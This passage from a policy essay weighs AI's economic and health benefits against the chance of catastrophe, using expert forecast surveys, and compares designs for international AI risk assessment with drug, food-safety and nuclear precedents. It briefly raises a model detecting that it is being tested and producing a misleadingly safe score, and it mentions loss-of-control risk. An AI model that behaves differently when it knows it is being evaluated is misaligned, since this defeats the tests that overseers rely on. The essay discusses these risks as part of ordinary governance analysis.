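The same arithmetic shows when it is worth waiting for evidence. Suppose a government faces a possible gain of 5 and a possible loss of 1,000. It is 95% sure that the chance of the loss is 0.1%, but thinks it might be 5%. Its average estimate is about 0.35%, which is below break-even, so deploying now would bring about +1.5 on average. If a year of testing would reveal which chance is right, the government could deploy only in the safer case, and its average result would rise to about +3.8. Waiting is worthwhile if the delay itself loses less than 2.3 units, nearly half of the possible gain. This argument fails if testing can't reveal the danger before release, or if a rival country deploys the system in the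 meantime.

### How large are the gains?

Published estimates of AI's economic benefits vary too much to settle the value of *B*. According to the UN panel, cautious economists expect AI to raise productivity by less than 1% in total over ten years, while others expect world output to be 5–7% higher by then. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold, but wages fall sharply and workers' share of income drops from around 60% towards zero.

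If output were 1% higher for 20 years, the gain in the example would be 20 units and the break-even chance about 2%. If output were 7% higher, the break-even chance would be about 12%. Better forecasts of the technology might not narrow this range much. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI will progress.

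### How likely is a catastrophe?

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The experts considered two scenarios. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and with rapid progress it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median answers from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

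| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Only the 0.08% figure is below the example's break-even chance of 0.5%. But rapid progress should also bring larger gains, so it would be wrong to change the risk without changing the benefit. At a 5% chance of catastrophe, the gamble has a positive expected value if the gain is more than about 53 units.

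A few weeks later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about benefits in the same two futures. In *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress was slow and 500,000 if it was rapid. The median forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 was 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress.

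These answers allow a rough comparison in lives. Rapid progress adds four percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe by 2050. A catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of the people alive today, or about 800 million, so the added risk amounts to at least 32 million deaths on average. If the gap in deaths from the three diseases widened steadily between now and 2050, rapid progress would save about 14 million lives. The added risk looks larger, but the comparison leaves out cancer, heart disease, higher incomes and everything after 2050, and counting them could reverse the result.

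A median also hides disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI discussed the chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The worried group put it at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%, and neither moved far towards the other. The result of combining such views depends on the method. If nine experts say 0.1% and one says 20%, the median is 0.1% but the mean is about 2%. In the example, a government would deploy the system if it used the median but not if it used the mean. The mean is better for calculating average loss, because the lone expert might be right.

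In a 2022 tournament, AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale by 2100 at 12%, while "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events, put it at about 2%. Track records don't show which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall.

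Much higher figures come from MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in which 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nobody took extra precautions. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts answered anonymously in three rounds in late 2025 and revised their answers after reading each other's reasons. But MIT's researchers counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, caused more than $100 billion of damage, or did comparable harm to something like privacy or democracy. A severe hurricane can cost $100 billion, which is less than 0.1% of the world's yearly output. Societies recover from such losses and learn from them, so these percentages can't be used for *p* when the loss is ten years' output.

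### Objections to the sum

The average outcome is a good guide for an insurer, who takes thousands of separate gambles and can expect the losses to even out, but humanity would take the gamble on AI only once. A cautious person could reasonably refuse to accept a 0.1% chance of ruin in exchange for a modest gain, even though the average outcome is positive.

The sum can also be too permissive. If output rose tenfold for 20 years, the gain would be 18,000 units, and the expected gain would exceed the expected loss even with a 94% chance of catastrophe. Hardly anyone would accept that gamble. Extra money matters less to people who are already rich, and people killed in the catastrophe wouldn't benefit from it.

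Putting a price on deaths is just as disputed. The US government values preventing one death at about $13 million. At that rate, 800 million deaths would cost about 90 years of world output. Scaling the figure down to average world incomes would bring the cost closer to 15 years of output, but scaling by income values a death in a poor country at less than one in a rich country. IPCC authors did this in a chapter of the 1995 assessment. After protests, the governments' summary recorded no consensus on how to value lives across countries.

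The largest disagreement is over how much to count people who don't yet exist. Suppose humanity would otherwise last another million years at its present size, with people living about 100 years. Extinction would then prevent about 10,000 times as many lives as it ended. If those lives count fully, a loss of 1,000 units becomes 10 million and the break-even chance falls to one in two million, which is far too small for any survey to measure. Some philosophers reject this reasoning because someone who is never born is not worse off. Others accept it and add that future people would lose little from a delay, since they would still inherit the cures and the wealth. A delay would mainly harm people alive now, some of whom would die waiting for a treatment. The argument about unborn people is also much weaker for a catastrophe that most of humanity survives.

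The people who gain from AI may not be the people who lose. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.3% and the loss is 1,000 units everywhere, but AI brings one country a gain of 5 and another a gain of 1. On average, the first country gains about 2 units and the second loses about 2. Such uneven gains are plausible. With rapid AI progress, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected growth in advanced economies to reach 5% a year in 2050, more than double the recent rate. Growth in developing economies would be close to 6%, compared with 4.4% in 2025. MIT's experts thought that AI users and the public were the most vulnerable to AI's risks, while developers and governments were the most responsible for reducing them. The World Commission on Dams rejected a "balance-sheet" approach because gains and losses can fall on different people.

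### How drug regulators decide

Drug regulators routinely weigh benefits against serious harms. US law requires a company to show that a new drug is safe, but every drug can have harmful side effects. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore treats a drug as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks, as the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) explains.

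FDA reviewers consider how serious the disease is, how well existing treatments work, the evidence about the new drug, the remaining uncertainty, and what could reduce the risks. They then make what the agency calls "an informed judgment" rather than adding these up into a score. They might accept a dangerous side effect in a drug for a fatal disease that has no other treatment, but reject it in a preventive medicine for healthy people. If the benefits outweigh the risks only for some patients, the agency can approve the drug for just those patients. The European Medicines Agency makes a similar judgment, and lists a drug's main good and bad effects in a table with the uncertainty about each.

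Several things make this easier than judging advanced AI:

- **Defined use:** the FDA approves a drug for a particular condition in particular patients. A general-purpose model has no single use, and the person who asks it about a tumour and the person who asks it about a pathogen may be using the same system. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that AI built for one diagnostic task does fit existing medical rules.
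- **Direct evidence:** companies test a drug on patients before it goes on sale, so reviewers can see both benefits and harms in the same trial.
- **Room to learn:** even a large trial can miss a rare side effect, just as the early record of reactors could not rule out rare accidents. Regulators can accept that uncertainty because they can watch for cases after approval, then add a warning or withdraw the drug. They couldn't do that if the first case were a global catastrophe.
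- **Who bears the risk:** the patient who might suffer a side effect is usually the patient the drug might cure, and can refuse it. Nobody can opt out of a pandemic.

The differences are smaller for a few drugs, such as opioid painkillers. When the FDA assesses these, it also counts the risk that people other than the patient will misuse them. The FDA can also restrict how a risky drug reaches patients, much as Anthropic limited access to the model that found the old flaw in OpenBSD.

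### Lists without a total

In the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024), an expert group set out ten benefits, such as faster scientific progress and productivity gains, and ten risks, such as more sophisticated cyberattacks and concentrated power. The group also listed ten policy priorities but did not calculate whether the benefits outweighed the risks.

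The two lists look balanced only because the group cut both to the same length. It started with 21 possible benefits and 38 risks, according to an OECD (2024) summary of one of the group's meetings, so it kept almost half of the benefits and about a quarter of the risks. A list also gives a small danger as much space as a fatal one. One of the group's priorities was to draw "red lines" that AI must not cross. A government that draws such a line has decided not to weigh the risks of that use against its benefits.

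### What a panel can state and what governments must decide

An expert panel can report what trials have measured, what tests have found and how far forecasters disagree, and express the uncertainty in ranges, as the IPCC does. It can ask experts about benefits and dangers under the same assumptions about progress, so that ministers don't compare benefits from one scenario with risks from another. It can also calculate how likely a catastrophe would have to be to cancel out the expected benefits, using several stated sizes of gain and loss, without recommending that anyone accept the risk.

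The chance of catastrophe is a question of evidence, even though nobody knows it, because an expert's estimate can be wrong. No experiment could show how much unborn people matter, how much a country should give up to avoid a small chance of ruin, or whether one country's gain can justify another's danger. Those decisions belong to governments, which answer to the people who would bear the consequences. Experts' preferences are a poor substitute because they can differ from the public's. Karger and colleagues found that experts strongly favoured targeted help for workers, such as retraining, while the public also supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5% of experts but 42% of the public expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be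 positive.

Some value judgements look like technical details. If a panel discounts future costs as steeply as many climate models do, a disaster 60 years away hardly counts. If it reports only the median forecast, it ignores how high the most worried experts' estimates are. The panel can publish its results under each choice. If it announced only a "10% chance of catastrophe", using MIT's definition, it would be deciding for its readers that $100 billion of damage belongs in the same category as a million deaths.

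## Which designs protect a risk assessment, and at what cost?

A panel can change its conclusions by choosing a different definition of catastrophe or a different discount rate, without misreporting any evidence. Governments that want experts to make these choices honestly can give the work to a separate organisation, or leave it with a broad panel and limit who may interfere.

### The case for two reports

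In July 2024, before the UN had agreed to set up its panel, the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative brought experts together to discuss who should assess AI's risks for the world. In the resulting paper, Pouget and colleagues concluded that no single institution could do the whole job, because governments want things from an assessment that are hard to combine. They want it to cover AI's benefits, but a broader report takes longer and gives them more to disagree about. They want it to rest on peer-reviewed research, but AI advances faster than journals publish, and companies hold much of the newest data. They also accept a text more readily if they have helped write it, but scientists working alone are quicker and can say more about uncertain dangers.

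Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce one every few years on a wide range of benefits and risks, with governments as closely involved as they are at the IPCC. Independent scientists would produce the other at least once a year, on the risks of advanced AI alone, continuing work that Britain had started. Governments might endorse its list of questions but would have little say over how the scientists answered them.

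They feared that a broad UN process would be too slow, too open to political pressure and too thinly spread to deal properly with advanced AI. They also advised against putting both reports under the UN, because negotiations over one could compromise the independence of the other. But they said that if the world could have only one report, a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable. They gave little argument for this, and they seem to have been judging which report governments would support rather than which would be more accurate.

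The UN General Assembly did not create the body that Pouget and colleagues had recommended. The UN panel's scientists write a report every year, and governments do not approve the text. Pouget and colleagues had warned against a similar arrangement because a scientist-led UN process might dilute the findings on risk without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The panel's first two publications don't show general dilution, and 117 governments voted for its members even though the vote gave them no control over what the members would write. It is too early to know whether those governments will act on findings they did not negotiate.

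The risk report also needs a permanent host. Pouget and colleagues rated three candidates on robustness, by which they meant the ability to keep working through political and commercial disputes. The candidates were the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD, and the International Science Council, a non-governmental body that coordinates scientific organisations.

| Possible host | Competent | Independent | Robust | Globally inclusive |
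|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

They offered these ratings only as a starting point, and the first row is out of date. The network looks less robust than it did in 2024 because the American institute now has the job of helping its country's AI industry. Britain still provides the secretariat.

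Pouget and colleagues wanted a loose link between the two reports. The UN could formally request the risk report as evidence and share some advisers with it, but neither body should wait for the other to publish or try to make the findings match. They also warned the UN against relying on the risk report alone for its account of advanced AI, because governments left out of that report might then reject the UN's report. Having Bengio as a chair of both is a much closer link than they proposed.

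### One panel with its own risk group

In spring 2025, while governments were negotiating the panel's terms, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published a different plan. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) called for a single panel covering opportunities and risks. Robert Trager had also helped write the two-track paper.

Their panel would have had a main committee of 15 to 20 experts and four working groups of about the same size. One group would assess the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, including loss of control. The others would cover AI's effects on the economy and society, access to the technology, and its uses in development. Each group would publish a report every six months, first as a draft that needed only the group's own approval. The risk group could therefore put its warnings on record before the main committee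 could soften them. To keep a link to the existing risk report, the plan suggested that the British AI institute, which supports that report, help lead the risk group.

Governments would have had more power than they have over the actual panel. A council of 40 member states would approve the annual report, and could change its wording if two-thirds of them agreed. That means 27 votes. At the IPCC, by contrast, one determined government can keep a sentence out of a summary. Suppose that each government has a 1% chance of objecting to a particular warning, and that they make up their minds independently. The chance that none of the IPCC's 195 members objects is

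0.99¹⁹⁵ ≈ 0.14,

so the warning would meet at least one objection 86% of the time. Under the Oxford plan, a lone objector would need 26 allies. The example flatters the plan, because governments with similar interests tend to object together. If most of the council hoped that AI would make their countries richer, 27 votes against an alarming passage might not be hard to find.

### Rules inside one body

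Separate working groups can keep hopes for a technology from influencing estimates of its danger. This worked fairly well at the IPCC, although optimism about carbon removal still reached the physical science report through shared emissions scenarios. An AI risk group could have the same problem if it borrowed its assumptions about adoption from colleagues who study AI's uses in development. Separation also stops protecting the risk estimates when one committee merges the groups' work into the summary that ministers read.

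A panel can also decline to judge whether the benefits outweigh the harms. Its members then don't have to bargain over a total, and nobody can use a large benefit to cancel out a harm. This helped supporters and opponents of dams sign the same report. It also suits countries that would weigh the same facts differently. Fournier-Tombs notes in The Global Observatory that governments that put innovation first may tolerate more risk. The drawback is that other people will work out a total themselves, as campaigners did with UNSCEAR's radiation doses after Chernobyl.

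Publishing dissent protects minority views that would otherwise disappear during negotiations. In the Oxford plan, any government on the council could add a dissenting footnote, and so could the panel's industry and civil society advisers if they were unanimous. Morse and colleagues also wanted the experts to include every credible position on a question. That matters most for catastrophic risks, because a summary of what everyone accepts will leave out a worrying estimate that only a quarter of the experts share.

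Publishing dissent has had mixed results. The interim AI risk report printed Ireland's objection, but neither later edition had a section for objections. Australia, Canada and the United States recorded reservations about the 2008 farming assessment, which made it easier for them to ignore the parts they disliked. A panel also has to decide which positions are credible, and if it accepts too many, a well-supported warning could look like one opinion among many.

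Disclosure lets readers correct for an expert's bias, while recusal keeps the expert out of the decision. Disclosure achieves little when an organisation collects declarations but doesn't publish them, as the WHO's troubles after the 2009 pandemic show. The UN panel's rules have the same gap. Four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

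The panel's donors have caused trouble too. The UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after Byline Times, a British news site, found close ties between the panel and funders of OpenAI and Anthropic (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*). The ties don't show that anyone altered a finding, and four days earlier the panel had published an unflattering account of what OpenAI's agents did. But critics had complained that it said too little about the company's legal liability. Readers who learn of a funding tie from a journalist rather than from the panel will find that complaint easier to believe.

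Stricter recusal rules would leave the panel with less knowledge. Even the Oxford plan, which kept people with current industry ties off the main committee, allowed former employees. Banning them too would exclude many of the people who know how developers train their models. No recusal rule addresses experts who share a company's outlook but have never taken its money.

Assured funding protects a body from donors who might stop paying after an unwelcome finding. Neither AI body has it. Britain supports the risk report, and the UN panel relies on donations and may need the General Assembly to renew it from September 2027. Pouget and colleagues counted project-by-project funding as a weakness of the International Science Council for this reason. Funding for UN agencies is also shrinking, and Tony Oweke writes in a Council on Foreign Relations article that they compete for it by lobbying governments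 to enlarge their mandates. But secure funding doesn't guarantee honesty or good work. The Atomic Energy Commission had plenty of money when it held back the Brookhaven estimates.

In adversarial review, a body invites people who disagree with a draft to attack it. The most ambitious version is the "science court", proposed by the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz in 1967. Advocates for each side would argue a factual question and cross-examine each other in front of scientists from neighbouring fields who had no stake in the answer. These judges would publish what they thought was known and leave the policy to elected politicians. A presidential advisory group recommended an experiment in 1976, but the government never set up the court. When Minnesota's governor offered one to farmers who were fighting a power line, the two sides could not agree on terms. The dispute was partly about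 whether the farmers should have to accept the line, which a court of scientists could not decide.

Less formal challenges have worked better. The American nuclear regulator withdrew its support for the Reactor Safety Study's summary after a review group that included industry researchers and sceptics examined it. That group had an existing calculation to check. On AI, the Forecasting Research Institute had people who were worried about the risk and people who were sceptical of it debate the chance of an existential catastrophe, and neither side changed its estimate much. A science court would probably have the same trouble, though its judges could report a range of probabilities instead of choosing a winner.

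### Separating the questions but not the staff

In the early 1980s, American industry groups wanted to move the assessment of chemical risks from regulators to a central panel of scientists. Congress asked for a study, and a National Research Council committee wrote *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book. The committee examined whether putting assessors and regulators in separate organisations would improve the assessments.

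The committee divided the work into risk assessment and risk management. Assessors ask whether a substance can cause harm, how much harm it does at each dose, how much people are exposed to, and what the overall risk is. Managers then decide what to do, taking account of costs, the law and politics. The committee's first recommendation was that agencies should keep a "clear conceptual distinction" between the two, as the National Academies text puts it. Under this functional separation, one organisation may do both jobs but must not let its preferred decision shape its estimate of the danger.

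Few agencies had gone further than that. The National Academies committee found that different people usually did the two jobs, but they often worked in the same unit and produced a single analysis. The committee did not recommend separating them, because it thought regulators needed to talk to assessors to understand the estimates and that moving the assessors elsewhere would cause delays. It wanted agencies to publish a written assessment before any important decision and to have independent scientists review it.

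It also recommended common guidelines for filling gaps in the evidence. For example, if a chemical gives rats cancer at high doses, assessors have to assume something about its effect on people at low doses. They can't tell from the data which assumption is right, and different assumptions can lead to very different risk estimates. If an agency picks its assumption in advance and uses it for every chemical, nobody can choose the one that clears a favoured product. AI assessors could similarly agree, before seeing any results, on how to treat a safe score from a model that may have detected that it was being tested.

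According to the policy magazine Regulation (1991), William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA in 1983, said that risk assessment must rest "only" on scientific evidence and consensus, and that people would lose confidence if they suspected anything else. The Red Book is more realistic, because its committee accepted that assessments contain policy judgements and asked agencies to make them openly. Assessors who could use only scientific consensus would have very little to report about a danger that has never occurred.

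Functional separation works only if managers respect it. The Atomic Energy Commission assigned reactor licensing and estimates of accident damage to different people, but it still withheld the estimates. Requiring it to publish them before any decision would have helped more than moving the scientists to another building.

### What mad cow disease changed

European governments went further after bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, spread through British cattle in the 1980s. Britain's Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food was responsible for both farmers' interests and food safety. In 1990 its minister, John Gummer, told schools they could keep serving beef "with complete confidence". In March 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. The disease has killed about 180 people in Britain.

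The public inquiry into BSE, led by the judge Lord Phillips, rejected the view that the ministry's dual mandate had corrupted its judgement, though this had seemed an obvious case. The Telegraph quoted the inquiry's conclusion that the charge of favouring farmers over consumers in policy decisions was "without foundation". The inquiry instead blamed the government's belief that the risk to people was remote, which left it "preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction", as The Caterer's *Conservatives misjudged risks of BSE* reported. According to Hansard (2000), the official record of Parliament, this belief also made officials less rigorous in carrying out measures to protect human health.

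An inquiry can miss an outlook that officials shared with farmers and never wrote down, so Phillips's finding does not completely rule out the dual mandate as a cause. But a ministry of health that thought the risk was remote could also have told people not to worry. A column in The Independent argued that the public had been deceived by a message that was more certain than the scientific evidence justified. Publishing the uncertainty would remedy that, wherever the scientists work.

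The inquiry also found that divided responsibility had done harm. The agriculture and health departments shared policy on BSE without any formal structure for working together, and The Telegraph quotes Phillips's view that an effective joint body might have improved the early response. The government also set up a working party of experts to advise on keeping infected cattle out of food, but Phillips thought this had merely delayed the decision by three months.

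In April 2000, before Phillips reported that October, Britain moved food safety from the farming ministry to a new Food Standards Agency, which answers to Parliament through health ministers. Just Food, a trade publication, said the agency was giving the independent advice that had been missing during the crisis. But that opinion dates from soon after the agency opened, and it doesn't show that the agency would have judged BSE any better.

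A 2002 European Union law created EFSA to assess risks from food, and left the European Commission and national governments to decide what to do about them. The British agency can assess a danger and act on it, but has no duty to help farmers. EFSA can't make rules, and it doesn't weigh a pesticide's dangers against its value to farmers. EFSA is therefore the closer model for a body that only assesses risks.

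A separate institution still needed the other protections. In 2012 the EU's auditors examined four agencies, including EFSA, and found that none handled conflicts of interest adequately. EFSA also kept relying on unpublished industry studies, and its use of them to assess glyphosate became a public scandal.

### What a second report costs

Two assessments of the same subject compete for the same few experts and define terms differently. The UN panel's definition of loss of control has a lower threshold than the risk report's, so two ministers could each cite an official source and still disagree about whether it had already happened. In Barbados in November 2026, Guterres asked countries to adopt common terminology and comparable evaluations, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026).

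Governments can also pick the report that suits them. In 1999 the EU's scientific advisers judged British beef safe to export again, but France's new food safety agency disagreed. France kept its ban for three more years and could cite scientists throughout. The agency may have been sincere, and the EU's advisers might have been wrong, so a second opinion is worth having. IARC's dispute with EFSA, for example, exposed a real weakness in how regulators used evidence. But a second opinion also gives every government an excuse to wait. A government that wanted to do nothing about catastrophic AI risk could cite whichever report gave that risk less space.

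The third drawback is weaker support from countries whose main concern is access to AI. In 2026 only 29 governments nominated advisers to the risk report. Guterres said that 111 countries joined talks about AI for the first time at the UN Dialogue that July, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Many of them put computing power and skilled people ahead of warnings about risk. Xinhua reported that even at the Barbados safety summit, participants proposed regional pools of processors to give poorer countries basic computing power.

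Access and safety also overlap in ways that a report on advanced AI's risks could miss. The UN panel's 22 November brief on building countries' capacity to use AI found that models work far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. Countries that test models in their own languages can therefore find dangers that developers in California or Beijing have missed.

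That brief and the earlier one on losing control suggest that publishing briefs on a single danger could be a cheaper alternative to a second institution. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted its September brief entirely to one danger, so the findings did not have to share space with material on schools and farming. The same 40 people can then publish on access without weakening the warning. However, the Council on Foreign Relations points out that briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The panel also chooses the subjects of its briefs, so a majority that preferred to write about development could stop producing briefs on catastrophe.

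### The call for independent oversight

In Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres called for a global framework to be ready within a year. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Countries that could not put these into practice alone would get help.

The call does not change the UN panel's role. According to Xinhua, Guterres told the Security Council the next day that the panel supplies the evidence and the Global Dialogue gives every country a voice. Xinhua's account has him speaking of the oversight separately. The panel still works under the General Assembly's 2025 resolution, and only the Assembly could give it more power.

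Judging by other industries, it would be a mistake to give the panel the power to approve AI models. The idea may appeal to some governments because the panel already exists and a new overseer would take years to set up. But companies would have much more to gain by influencing a panel that could hold up their products, and members who had cleared a model would find it awkward to report later that it was dangerous. European food regulation avoids these problems because the risk assessors don't approve products.

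The panel will come under more pressure even if its duties stay the same. If governments write rules that take effect when the panel finds a specified danger, its wording will determine what companies may sell. Members' undisclosed interests and the panel's dependence on donors would then matter far more. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to lead the negotiations.
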